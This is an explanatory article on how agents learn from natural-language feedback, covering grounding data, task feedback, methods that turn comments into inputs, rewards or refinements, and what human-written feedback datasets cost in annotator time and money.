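# Datasets for teaching agents to use natural-language feedback: what they cost and how they limit automation

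## What is natural-language feedback, and how does an agent learn from it?

Natural-language feedback is commentary in ordinary words on what an agent does, such as what went wrong, what to change or what to try next. An "agent" here is a system that observes a situation, chooses actions and can learn to choose better ones, such as a character in a simple computer game, a robot or a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT). People do much of their teaching by talking, which takes no programming or special equipment. But an agent can learn from feedback only if it can connect the words to its own situation and actions, and somebody or something has to produce the feedback. Both require data.

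### Learning from a number

Much of the research on language feedback starts from reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Farama's *Fetch*, a small simulated world for experiments, has all the parts. The agent stands in a grid of squares among a few keys and balls of different colours. It receives a mission, say "fetch a blue key", and sees a patch of seven by seven squares. At each step it turns left, turns right, moves forward or picks something up. The rule by which it chooses its next action is its policy, usually a neural network. The score is the reward. For the right object the agent earns

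1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed),

so a blue key halfway through the allowance is worth 0.55, and a quicker find is worth more. Picking up the wrong object ends the run with a reward of zero, and an agent that runs out of time also gets zero. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. An untrained policy moves more or less at random, and it has to stumble on the right key many times before colour begins to matter.

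The agent cannot tell from the zero alone whether it grabbed a red key or never reached a key. *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem in a similar grid world. The agent could reach a better position by going right and up towards a blue key, but a reward rates only what the agent has already done and gives no information about the actions it passed over. Rewards for text also lose information. In an example from *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), a critique of a redundant but correct answer and a critique of a compact answer full of typos might both be converted to a reward of 0.8.

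### What a person can say instead

Suppose an agent's mission is to fetch the blue key, but it picks up a red one. Someone watching could respond in several ways, which the table lists alongside signals that contain no explanation.

| Signal | Example in the key world | What the agent can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | The attempt failed |
| Preference comparison | The second run was better than the first | Which of two attempts to favour, with no reason |
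| Demonstration | A full run: turn left, forward, forward, pick up the blue key | Every action, for this layout of the room |
| Instruction | "Turn left and go forward" | What to do now |
| Hint | "The blue key is somewhere behind you" | Something useful, from which it must work out the steps |
| Correction | "Pick up the blue key instead of the red one" | What to replace, and with what |
| Critique | "You took the first key you saw and ignored its colour" | Where the attempt went wrong, though not always the remedy |
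| Description | "Keys of the wrong colour are worth nothing" | A fact that also holds in other rooms |

Researchers classify feedback in different ways, and their categories overlap. *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Xi, He and colleagues, 2024) separates hindsight, which comments on past actions, from foresight, which guides future ones. A critique is hindsight, a hint is foresight, and a correction has some of each. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023), a set of test problems for agents that learn from language, makes the same distinction and also divides comments by whether they concern something good or something bad. This gives four types: why a past action was right, why it was wrong, what to do next and what to avoid. A fifth type is the reward put into words, which makes ordinary reinforcement learning a special case of learning from language. *Mapping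 out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies feedback by whether the person intends to evaluate, instruct or describe. It counts a correction as instruction, because a correction tells the agent what it did wrong and how to fix it.

The choice between instructing and describing has a precise treatment. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, imagine a guide who teaches a novice to pick mushrooms. The guide can name a mushroom to pick ("take the spotted red one") or give the value of a feature ("blue is worth −2"). If the novice will make H choices after hearing the advice, the guide values a remark at

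U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future,

where U_present is the expected reward on the patch in front of them and U_future is the average over patches the novice might meet later. With H = 1 only the present patch counts. In simulations over 84 possible patches, instructions earned the highest possible average reward at short horizons, but descriptions did better as H grew. The reason is simple enough. An instruction to take the spotted red mushroom is useless in a patch that has none, and the simulated novice then picks at random, whereas the value of blue applies wherever something is blue. So the most explicit remark is not always the most informative one. It depends on how long the agent will be on its own.

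Preference comparisons are the usual way to train language models on human judgement, but they convey very little information. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) give this as their reason for using written comments in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. An example in *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, shows the difference. In the source text, artificial intelligence could revolutionise industries but raises ethical concerns, and the model's summary is "AI can change industries." A rater might score the summary 0.7 for relevance, whereas a written comment that it misses the ethical concerns shows the model what to add.

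A demonstration carries more information than a reward or a written comment, but it is harder to provide. To demonstrate a task to a robot, a person may need equipment for steering it remotely, as Cheng and colleagues note, while anyone can talk to it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places written feedback in the middle, richer than a reward and easier to provide than a demonstration. That ordering seems generally right, though a one-word comment may hold no more information than a score, and some comments take real work to write.

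### One complete record

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) used feedback as training data in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*. They hired annotators to comment on faulty programs written by a language model and to repair them.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | Write a Python function that adds up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. For 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 7 the answer is 37 |
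| Attempt | Sort the list and add up the first three numbers |
| Feedback | The program takes the three smallest numbers, not the three smallest positive ones: "It needs to disregard negatives and 0" |
| Refinement | The same program with one new line at the start, which drops every number that is not above zero |
| Outcome | The refinement passes the task's tests |

The faulty program gives the right answer on the task's example because the example list contains no negative numbers. It fails only on the tests that Chen and colleagues held back. A reward based on those tests would be zero, and the model would have to learn on its own that the error involved the word "positive". Their collection has 195 such records.

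An agent in a game or a simulated household can receive comments at every step, so its training record has a different form. Xi and colleagues store a description of the task followed by a long, repeating sequence of reward, state, action and comment. The network learns to predict the next action from all the preceding entries, including comments, without a separate refinement step. When the comments included both hindsight and foresight, average performance on four sets of tasks rose from 37.95% without language to 47.81%. A program with access to an expert's choice at each step supplied the comments, so the gain shows how much accurate comments help, but not how much an ordinary person's would.

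### From the comment to a better policy

An agent can use feedback without any lasting change to its policy. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes two lines of work in its summary of the field. In one, a model revises its output after criticism, or keeps written reflections for its next attempts, but its parameters don't change. In the other, researchers use the comments in training so that the agent does better later, even when nobody comments.

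Scheurer and colleagues do this in three steps. First, a person comments on a model's summary of a text, and a language model writes several refinements based on the comment. A language model then picks the refinement that best follows the comment. Finally, the original model trains on the source text paired with the chosen refinement. This pair leaves out the comment, which served only to produce a better example, so the model learns to write the better summary directly. Chen and colleagues use the same method for programs, but they choose refinements with tests instead of a language model. The share of problems their model solved on the first try rose by ten percentage points.

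Song and colleagues build the idea into reinforcement learning. The model sees a task x₀, its first attempt y₀ and a comment c₀, then writes a revised attempt y₁. If training only rewards good answers in both rounds, the model gets better at using comments, but its first attempts, which are what most users want, hardly improve. So Song and colleagues train the model to produce y₁ from x₀ alone. This is called distillation, which means training a model to do without help what it, or another model, did with help.

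Song and colleagues weight each revised answer by its score minus the average score of the first attempts. Suppose that two of eight first attempts are correct and that all eight are correct after comments. Each revised answer then counts for 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and this weight shrinks only as the model gets more first attempts right without comments. Subtracting the average of the revised answers instead would give each one 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing. Their other method trains the model to predict the comments, which also lets it criticise its own work later.

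Chen and colleagues tested whether the content of feedback matters or a second try helps regardless. On problems their model had never solved, comments on the actual fault led to a correct program within ten tries 13.8% of the time, compared with 4.0% for comments unrelated to the program. But feedback doesn't always need to be detailed to help. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) examined questions that language models still got wrong on all four tries after reinforcement learning. Step-by-step critiques led to some correct refinements, and so did critiques that gave only the verdict "right" or "wrong". Part of the benefit therefore probably comes from being told to look again.

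### Grounding data and task feedback

All of this assumes that the agent understands the comment. A policy can't use "Pick up the blue key instead" if it has never linked the word "blue" to anything on the grid. Grounding means learning these links between the words of the feedback and the objects, states and actions they refer to. Sumers and colleagues' model of the mushroom guide assumes that the guide and the listener already share these links.

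Watkins and colleagues train grounding in a separate phase. Their agent first practises on simple tasks in which it earns reward for following advice such as "go left". A coach then uses that kind of advice to teach it a new task, which it must eventually perform without the coach. Grounding data pairs language with situations and actions, and teaches the agent to understand feedback. Task feedback consists of comments on the agent's attempts at a particular task. An agent may carry its understanding of "left" from one maze to the next, but it still needs someone to advise it in the new maze.

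*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) is an early illustration of how much data an agent may need to ground language. It presents a grid world whose instructions, such as "put the red ball next to the box on your left", come from a small artificial subset of English that still allows about 2.48 × 10¹⁹ different sentences. Some instructions leave things out, so an agent that has to open a locked green door must work out for itself that it needs the green key. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues thought the amount of data required was arguably the main obstacle to having a human teach such an agent, and they used a program as the teacher instead.

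The same kind of record can serve as grounding data or as task feedback. Chen and colleagues used comments and annotators' repairs from one group of programming problems as grounding data, to train a separate model to repair programs according to comments. On another group of problems, this repair model used people's comments as task feedback to fix programs, and the researchers then trained the original model on the successful repairs. If a model could already repair code from comments, the first group would be unnecessary, but people would still have to write the comments for the second.

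### The claim about datasets

Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi (2024), in *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments*, name the need for a dataset as one of the shortcomings of research in which people or language models guide an agent. Their passage on it, section 5.6 of the survey, is three sentences long. It speaks of one dataset that familiarises the agent with both the task and the feedback, so it does not separate grounding data from task feedback. It contains four claims:

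1. Most work that uses natural-language feedback, largely from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, needs a dataset of this kind.
2. Such a dataset is laborious to obtain, and it is not always available.
3. Obtaining it takes expertise in the domain or the task.
4. Because the work needs human supervision and expertise, the result may be less automation.

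## Why does an agent need data before it can use feedback?

Suppose someone watching an agent in a maze tells it to "go left of the door". The agent's neural network takes in the sentence as numbers, and before training its weights are random. The sentence will change the probabilities of the agent's actions, because a different input gives a different output, but the change is unrelated to what the sentence means. It might lower the chance of turning left from 25% to 24% and raise the chance of picking something up from 25% to 27%. "Go right of the door" would cause some other small shift, also unrelated to its meaning.

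To learn what feedback means, an agent needs examples in which the words vary with what is worth doing. These examples have to teach it more than which word goes with which object or action, as Goyal, Niekum and Mooney explain in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). An agent told to "Jump over the snake" in a video game may first have to walk several steps to reach the snake, which the instruction doesn't mention. The agent must also cope with different phrasings of the same instruction, since one person says "jump", another says "hop", and a third names only the key that lies beyond the snake.

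The training examples also have to be ones where the agent can't do well without using the advice. If a door is in front of the agent whenever the advice is "open the door", a policy that opens every door it sees will do well in training without learning what the sentence means. Watkins and colleagues identify this as a weakness of their own method.

Researchers have mostly linked feedback to an agent's behavior in one of three ways. They give the policy the feedback as an extra input, turn it into a reward, or use it to rewrite a failed attempt.

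### Words as an input to the policy

Watkins and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It has a set of possible states and actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. They define a coaching-augmented Markov decision process by adding a set of coaching functions, each of which gives the agent one form of advice about what to do next, either at every step or occasionally. The goal is still a policy π(a | s, τ), which picks an action a from the state s and the task τ alone.

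Training starts with a grounding phase. The agent learns a helper policy q(a | s, τ, c), which sees the advice c as well as the state and the task, and it does so by maximising the expected value of

Σ r(s, a, c).

The advice c is an input to the reward because the reward depends on whether the agent followed it. The agent can quickly learn to move left when told to, because this is much easier than crossing a maze.

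In the improvement phase, a coach talks the helper policy through a new task, giving a few directions where a demonstrator would have to supply every step. The system records the states and actions, then trains π to copy the actions without seeing the advice. In the evaluation phase, π does the task alone. The coach can also comment after π has made an attempt by itself, and q can then work out what π should have done at each step. Commenting afterwards worked at least as well as live advice in two kinds of maze, but less well in BabyAI's grid world.

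Abstract advice is harder to ground because an agent told to "open the blue door" may need many correct steps before anything confirms that it understood. Watkins and colleagues therefore use simple advice to teach abstract advice. A coach leads the agent through a task with step-by-step directions the agent already understands, while the system records which abstract advice would have fitted each moment. A new policy then learns to produce the same actions from the abstract advice alone. Only the simplest form of advice has to be learned by trial and error. In some environments, this method grounded advice that trial and error had failed to ground.

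Watkins and colleagues measure cost in "advice units", and count one for every piece of advice, every demonstrated step and every reward. In Point Maze, where the agent steers a point through a two-dimensional maze, the best form of advice took 8 times fewer units than demonstrations and over 20 times fewer than reinforcement learning with a reward at each step. These totals include the cost of grounding, and four test environments were enough to make that cost worthwhile. More generally, if grounding costs G units and a new task costs A units to coach and D units to demonstrate, grounding pays for itself after

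G ÷ (D − A)

tasks. For a simulated four-legged robot, the number may be much higher than the three tasks that Watkins and colleagues tried.

The figure of 20 assumes that a person supplies every reward, although a program often can. All units also count the same, although a sentence takes longer to give than a click. The best advice in Point Maze was a pair of numbers that gave the next waypoint relative to the agent's position, not language. The agent learned far more slowly when it received the waypoint's absolute position, even though that holds the same information. The only sentences in the study were BabyAI's subgoals, such as "Open the blue door", which a program wrote. So the experiment shows that advice can take little human effort once an agent understands it, but it doesn't show that ordinary speech would take as little.

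Coached agents also stopped improving sooner. In two mazes for the four-legged robot, reinforcement learning came close to perfect success after a million units, while coaching levelled off at a lower success rate.

The trials with people showed that people can coach these agents, but were too small to show how well. Researchers at Berkeley coached each agent for 30 minutes by clicking on a screen, after a program had done the grounding. With the four-legged robot, in two runs per condition, the coached agents did about as well as agents that had received 3,000 more units of reward from a program. In BabyAI, with three runs per condition, the agents had to open a locked door, which they had never encountered in training. The coached agents did slightly worse on average than agents trained on 30 minutes of demonstrations, and their results varied more.

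An earlier system, described in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, 2017), used language to guide exploration in the arcade game Frogger. A network learned to reconstruct a situation and an action from a description of them. On new maps, the agent multiplied its own probability for each action by the network's probability and rescaled the results to add up to one. If the agent was undecided between two moves and the network favoured one by 80 to 20, the agent chose that move 80% of the time. The influence of language faded as the agent gained experience, so that bad advice did no lasting harm. The agents learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learners. But here too, simulated trainers produced the descriptions, and their examples of play came from 1,000 trained agents. Neither experiment tested grounding data written by people.

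### Words turned into reward

Goyal and colleagues did use people to describe play in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent must climb ladders, dodge skulls and collect keys, and gets a reward only after a long series of correct moves. They cut recordings of 20 human games into 2,708 three-second clips. For each clip, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, wrote what they would tell a friend to do to play the same way, which produced about 8,100 descriptions. Goyal and colleagues threw out sets that contained remarks like "Good game!" or repeated nearly the same sentence, and kept 6,870 descriptions. They did not correct what remained, so the data includes "wait" and "ladder dwon and running this away".

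Goyal and colleagues used this data to train a network to judge whether a description fits a stretch of play. The network takes in the description and how often the player used each of the game's 18 actions, but not the screen images, and outputs the probability that the two are related. Matching examples pair a clip's action counts with its own description. Mismatched examples pair those counts with another clip's description, or random counts with the original description. They made 160,000 training pairs by sampling different stretches of each clip.

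When an agent later learns a new task, it receives a one-sentence instruction, and the network rates its play after every step. Let φ be the probability that the actions fit the instruction minus the probability that they don't. The extra reward at step t is

γ × φ(t) − φ(t − 1),

where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the network is undecided, so that φ is 0. The agent moves left as instructed and the probability of a match rises to 0.7, which makes φ equal to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The agent earns 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.4. If it then wanders off and φ returns to 0, it loses 0.4 again. An agent therefore can't collect endless reward by going back and forth, and Goyal and colleagues prove that the extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. It only helps the agent find that policy sooner.

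Goyal and colleagues tested this on 15 tasks, with 500,000 training steps per run. Agents with the language reward completed 1,529 episodes on average, and agents without it completed 903. That is a gain of 69%, although they report 60%. The agents with the language reward reached 903 episodes after 358,464 steps. They learned faster on 11 of the 15 tasks, more slowly on one, and at about the same rate on the other three.

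Because the network only counts actions, it can't use words that refer to objects. Given the instruction "go left of the door", it would reward going left, wherever the door was. It also ignores order, so it treats "left, then down" and "down, then left" as the same instruction. Some action words are ambiguous too. The game has separate actions for jumping, jumping left and jumping right, but people say "jump" for all of them, and the one task where language hurt performance was described with phrases like "Jump once then down". Language still helped overall, probably because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction, such as climbing a ladder.

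The sentences in this experiment are instructions the agent receives before it starts. Ling and Fidler (2017), in *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback*, had already turned comments on an agent's mistakes into rewards. Their agent wrote captions for photographs. If it wrote "a cat sitting on a sidewalk", a person might respond, "There is a dog on a sidewalk, not a cat." A second network learned to use such comments to mark each phrase of a new caption as correct, wrong or not relevant. These marks became rewards, positive for "a dog" and negative for "a cat" in this example.

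To train this network, annotators rated 9,000 captions. For 4,174 of the faulty ones, they also wrote a comment, highlighted the wrong phrase and typed in the right one. The highlighting and retyping connected the comment to the caption. The problem was easier than Goyal and colleagues' in one respect, because the agent's output was text and the network could compare it with the comment without using the photograph.

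### Words turned into a refinement

That advantage is even greater for programs, because a computer can test them. Chen and colleagues use a repair model to write several new versions of a failed program based on a person's comment, then train the original model only on the versions that pass the tests.

Ideally, the model would train on programs drawn in proportion to exp(βR), where R is 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails, and β sets how strongly to favour success. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly. One could let the model write programs and keep the ones that pass, but this yields nothing on a task the model never solves. Using comments to repair failed programs provides another supply, and some of the repaired programs pass.

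The approach works only if the repair model can follow a comment. The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes all the tests. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts does. If 3 out of 30 sampled programs are correct, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 72%. When Chen and colleagues gave their 6.1-billion-parameter model a worked example and comments on tasks it had always failed, its pass@1 was 2.0%. They then trained a copy on 44 tasks, each with a failed program, a comment and an annotator's repair. This repair model reached a pass@1 of 19%, and pass@10 rose from 13.8% to 47%. The first measurement covered all the failed tasks with comments, while the second covered only the 128 that the repair model had not trained on, but a difference this large is unlikely to come from the choice of tasks.

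Forty-four examples is a tiny grounding dataset next to Goyal and colleagues' 6,870 descriptions. It was probably enough because the model had already been trained on a great deal of English and code, and could already partly interpret a phrase like "disregard negatives" in a program. It had to learn how to repair code on request, but perhaps little about what the words meant. The annotators also made the task easier, because they could pick failed programs that looked simple to fix. The repair model succeeded less often when a comment addressed more bugs.

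The repair model produced at least one correct version for 78 of the 128 tasks. Chen and colleagues trained the original model on these correct versions, which raised the share of 100 test problems it solved on the first try from 26% to 36%. Training on the annotators' own repairs instead raised it to 33%, while training on the benchmark's official solutions lowered it to 22%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the official solutions looked too unlike what the model would write. The three-point lead over the annotators' repairs is small for 100 problems, but it suggests that people can write only the comments and leave the repairs to a model.

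### What pretrained language models changed

Since then, language models have made even the 44 examples unnecessary in many cases. *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) turns comments into rewards, as Goyal and colleagues did, but uses an existing language model to interpret the comments instead of collecting descriptions to train on.

The main test is a grid of 5 by 10 squares with a few household objects on it. An agent takes ten steps, up or right, and should follow a path that only the human evaluator can see. After each attempt, the evaluator writes a comment. The language model receives the comment, the squares that the agent visited and the positions of the objects. Its standing instructions explain the setting, include some examples and tell it to decide first whether the comment is an evaluation or a suggested correction. The model then returns a list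 of squares, each marked good or bad. For example, if the comment is "Go above the clock", the model marks the square above the clock as good.

The agent starts by giving each square a 0.5 probability of being on the path. One good mark raises its estimate for that square to 0.75, and one bad mark lowers it to 0.25. It then plans the route with the highest total and tries again.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recruited 26 people, most of them university students, who gave four comments per path. Without guidance on how to comment, no experiment ended with a perfect path. Some people wrote comments like "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the agent couldn't see the path or the star. Others compared the latest attempt with an earlier one, which the language model had no record of. The researchers then gave evaluators a short list of tips, which told them to judge each attempt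 separately, avoid mentioning the path or the star, and describe places instead of movements. With these tips, 25.5% of the experiments ended with a perfect path, compared with 25.0% when the agent was told the truth about every square it had visited and 0% with preference comparisons.

After a single comment, the agent did better than one that learned the truth about its squares, because a comment can point to a square that the agent hasn't tried. It did better even though the language model's marks were often wrong (with the tips, 70.6% were correct).

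The tips recommend remarks such as "You should go to the left of the couch." That sentence is very close to "go left of the door", which means nothing to an untrained policy, but it now works without any grounding dataset. "Turn right later" does not work in this system, but only because the researchers chose to reward places and not movements. They could change that by rewriting the instructions to the language model.

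Better language models helped. Given the same comments, GPT-3.5 led to a perfect path 9.8% of the time, and Sonar Reasoning, the best model tested, did so 31.4% of the time. These models are all old now, so current ones may well do better. But no model got above 8.8% on the comments that people wrote without tips. Some of those comments referred to things that no reader of the text could know, so a better model wouldn't solve that problem.

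The method also worked on two harder problems. A simulated robot arm with two joints improved its reward by 40% after ten comments that referred to coloured circles near it. Ten comments were also enough for an agent to make an orange X on the front face of a Rubik's cube, while an agent that received two points for every correct square got stuck with three of the five squares in place. A person who saw this could write that the top right corner should be orange, but a fixed reward formula doesn't adapt in this way.

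Someone still has to write the instructions for each new environment, choose the examples and give the language model a list of landmarks. In the grid, an image recognition program trained on a large collection of labelled photographs found the landmarks. The link between words and the world therefore still comes from data, but other people had already collected it for other purposes. The researcher's remaining work is closer to an afternoon's writing than to a crowdsourcing project. Agents that work entirely in text, such as the models in Song and colleagues' experiments, often don't need even this preparation, because the comment and the attempt are both text.

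### Corrections for robots

Robots are much further behind. The leading approach is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a sentence and outputs the robot's movements. Although such models usually start from a network that has already learned from images and text, they mostly don't understand corrections unless their training included something similar.

Park, Kim and colleagues tested this with five models in a simulator (*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, 2026). They distinguish what a robot should do ("put the carrot on the plate") from how it should do it ("grasp the carrot by its green end"), and a correction is usually about how. They collected failed runs and had a language model watch each one, then write a correction. In a manual check, 44 out of 50 corrections described the actual failure. They then reran each failure in three ways: with a new random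 seed and no comment, with the correction, and with a reversed correction (up instead of down, or left instead of right). A robot that understood the words should do best with the correction and worst with its reverse.

| Models | Failed runs | Succeeded on a plain retry | With the correction | With the reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
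| Two models designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| All five, with extra training on the original instructions | 1,046 | 13.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| All five, trained on detailed instructions | 963 | 14.4% | 12.1% | 9.6% |

The plain retry had an advantage because it used a new seed, while the corrections kept the seed that had led to failure. Comparing correct with reversed corrections is fairer, and that difference was not statistically significant for any of the five original models, so the content of the correction hardly mattered. In *VLA-Trace* (2026), even replacing the name of the target object in the instruction did not reliably send the robot to a different object.

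Park and colleagues attribute this to the training data. In a standard robot dataset, each recording has one sentence, such as "put the carrot on the plate", which stays the same while the robot reaches, grips, lifts and lowers. A model can identify the task from that sentence and get everything else it needs from the camera, just as an agent in a maze can learn to open any door in front of it.

To test the idea, they kept the recordings and changed only the instructions. A language model wrote a sentence for each segment of each recording, based on public labels of the robot's movements. This produced 272,662 instructions for 43,771 recordings. After training on them, the models moved in the direction given by a correction about 84% of the time, compared with about 53% after the same amount of training on the original instructions. Chance is 50%. Success rates improved much less (last row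 of the table), since a robot can move in the right direction and still fail to grip the object.

The improvement was also largely limited to the kinds of instructions in the new data. Park and colleagues built tasks that a robot can solve properly only by using the instruction. In one, an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot and the instruction gives the open side. Every successful run went straight over the barrier. In another, the robot should grasp the carrot by a particular end, and the retrained models chose the right end in 35% of their successes, which is no better than guessing. Most of the new sentences described a direction of movement, and very few mentioned the side or part of an object. A robot trained on them might well respond to "go left" but be unable to use "of the door". More sentences of the same kind would probably not help, since the robot had already been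 trained on a quarter of a million. The experiments covered one simulated robot arm on short tasks, with a light form of retraining, so a larger effort might achieve more.

The company Physical Intelligence has made that larger effort. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes its robot model, which is trained on recordings from many robots and tasks, with detailed text for individual segments. A person can talk the robot through a new job, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company can then use the record of that conversation to train a second policy that instructs the robot, so that it can do the job without a person. This is close to the plan of Watkins and colleagues, which moves from grounding to coaching to independence, but the grounding phase now consists of training on a very large collection of annotated recordings.

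The alternative is to leave the robot model unchanged and have a language model translate feedback into adjustments to the robot's movements. This way, no one has to collect examples of corrections. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately narrow version of this approach. A person watches a failure and writes something like "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds." A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system adds a small downward push during that window while the robot otherwise moves as usual.

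Kwon and colleagues also tried the corrections on a real robot arm after moving its base, which made it miss its grasps. Success rose from 10 out of 30 trials to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 with a new object. Luck on a second try is unlikely to explain these gains, because the robot had failed nearly every time outside the area it knew from training. The simulated results are harder to interpret. The corrections turned 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks into successes, but Kwon and colleagues ran no plain retries for comparison, and Park and colleagues' experiment shows how much a retry can achieve. When Kwon and colleagues applied one correction to all 50 runs of a task instead of only the failures, 5 of 9 failures became successes, but 8 of 41 successes became failures.

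Such a push can only fix an error of distance, force or timing. Kwon and colleagues sorted the failures of two robot models on unfamiliar instructions, and these errors accounted for only 22% to 23% of the failing instructions. About half were misunderstandings of phrases like "the middle bowl", which the robot took to mean the bowl in the middle of the camera image rather than the middle one in the row, and a push cannot direct the robot to the other bowl. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 trials, with or without a correction. The robot also learns nothing from the correcting sentence, so it needs a new one the next time the setting changes.

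A language model that writes the robot's program can accept a wider range of corrections. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), a supervisor comments in ordinary language, a coding agent finds and changes the relevant part of the program, and the result goes into a library of skills for later tasks. On long tasks, including folding cloth, this system outperformed vision-language-action models (VLAs), and it needed less human help as the library grew. The feedback here changes code, which language models handle well. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) instead adapts the language to what the robot model can follow. It keeps that model fixed, searches for wordings that happen to produce the desired behaviour, and trains a language policy to use them.

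Stronger language models will not necessarily close the gap by themselves. Kwon and colleagues cite an early evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, controlled robots directly. It did well on tasks that depend on meaning, but it misjudged how high to lift, what angle to approach from or when to correct, even when it seemed to understand what to do.

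## What does a dataset of human-written feedback cost?

Even an agent that understands every comment needs somebody to write the comments. When people do the writing, most of the cost follows from a short formula:

cost per usable record = (hourly pay × time per item × annotators per item) ÷ yield + overheads.

Suppose annotators, who are paid to write or check training data, earn $20 an hour and take three minutes to write a comment. Each comment then costs $1. If two annotators comment on each item, the item costs $2. If the yield, which is the share of collected items that pass quality checks, is 50%, each usable record costs $4. Overheads for recruitment, instructions, software and checking add to this cost and are spread over all the usable records.

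### How long a comment takes

Scheurer and colleagues timed their annotators at three tasks. The annotators read Reddit posts and a language model's summaries of them. They picked the better of two summaries, commented on the most important flaw in a third, and wrote an ideal summary of their own.

| Task | Average time | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 61.5 seconds | One choice |
| Comment | 182.5 seconds | 20 tokens (words or parts of words) |
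| Ideal summary | 195.5 seconds | 41 tokens |

Writing a comment took three times as long as making a comparison, and only 13 seconds (7%) less than writing an ideal summary. The 13-second difference could be chance, since each average has a standard error of about 6 seconds. The ideal summaries were twice as long as the comments, so they should have taken much longer if typing were the main work. Annotators probably spent most of their time reading the post and deciding what a summary should contain, which both writing tasks require.

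The real difference in time might be larger or smaller than the measured one. The same person did all three tasks for a post, so the time spent reading it may be counted under only one of them. Scheurer and colleagues also left times under 20 seconds or over 7 minutes out of the averages.

At these speeds, annotating 5,000 posts takes about 85 hours for comparisons, 253 hours for comments or 272 hours for ideal summaries. Scheurer and colleagues collected all three for 5,000 posts. A model trained on refinements based on the comments wrote summaries that judges preferred to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. For a model trained on the annotators' ideal summaries, the figure was 28.9%. So the comments were at least as useful as the ideal summaries and took slightly less time to write.

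The comparisons did better than either and took a third of the hours. Scheurer and colleagues used them to train a second model that picks the best of 64 summaries. This shifts part of the cost from annotation to computing, because the system has to write 64 summaries for each one a user requests. Using comments and comparisons together brought the win rate against human-written summaries to 50.8%, or about even.

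Comments may save more time when a good answer is hard to write. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), workers checked a model's answers to factual questions against reference passages, marked what was false, irrelevant or missing, and then corrected the answers. This took about 6 minutes and cost $1.65 per question, or $16.50 an hour. Writing an answer from scratch had taken about 15 minutes in an earlier project, around 60% of which was saved. However, marking errors in an answer is not the same as writing a critique. Comparisons don't seem to have been any quicker, since workers also needed about 6 minutes to compare four answers to a question.

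Comments on a model's intermediate steps can be quicker to write. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built MINT, a set of 586 test problems in reasoning, programming and household tasks. A language model gets up to five turns at each problem, and a user can comment along the way. The researchers estimated that a person needs 96 seconds per comment, so 100 comments cost $90 at a US wage of about $34 an hour. A problem may need several comments, and by their figures, human comments on one model's attempts at all 586 problems would cost about $1,400. They had another language model play the user instead.

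The slowest work was on computer programs. Chen and colleagues paid an average of $23 per sample, and a sample took 27 minutes, which is about $51 an hour for tasks meant for beginning programmers. In that time, annotators had to choose a faulty program, explain the fault and repair it, so the cost covers both the feedback and a demonstration. Chen and colleagues believe that describing a fault is often less work than fixing it, because a repair can involve looking through documentation, reorganising the code and testing it. They didn't time the two parts separately, so the cost of the feedback alone is unknown.

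The time per sample also varied widely. A tenth of the samples took 4 minutes or less, and another tenth took 43 minutes or more. A budget based on timing a few easy samples could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Several people for one record

People disagree about what is wrong with an answer, and some misread it. One remedy is to pay several people to comment on the same answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this for the chipmaker Nvidia in *HelpSteer3*. Through two outside companies, they recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries to comment on language models' responses to all kinds of requests, including requests for code and requests in 13 languages other than English.

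Each annotator read two responses to the same request before finalising either comment, which discouraged harsh judgements of small flaws. Each comment had to be 2 to 10 sentences long and open with a fixed phrase that rated the response as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. These ratings let the researchers compare annotators without interpreting what they wrote.

Three to five people commented on each response. Wang and colleagues kept the feedback from the three whose ratings agreed most, because an early inspection suggested that outliers were usually mistaken. If even the closest three ratings were too far apart, the researchers dropped the response.

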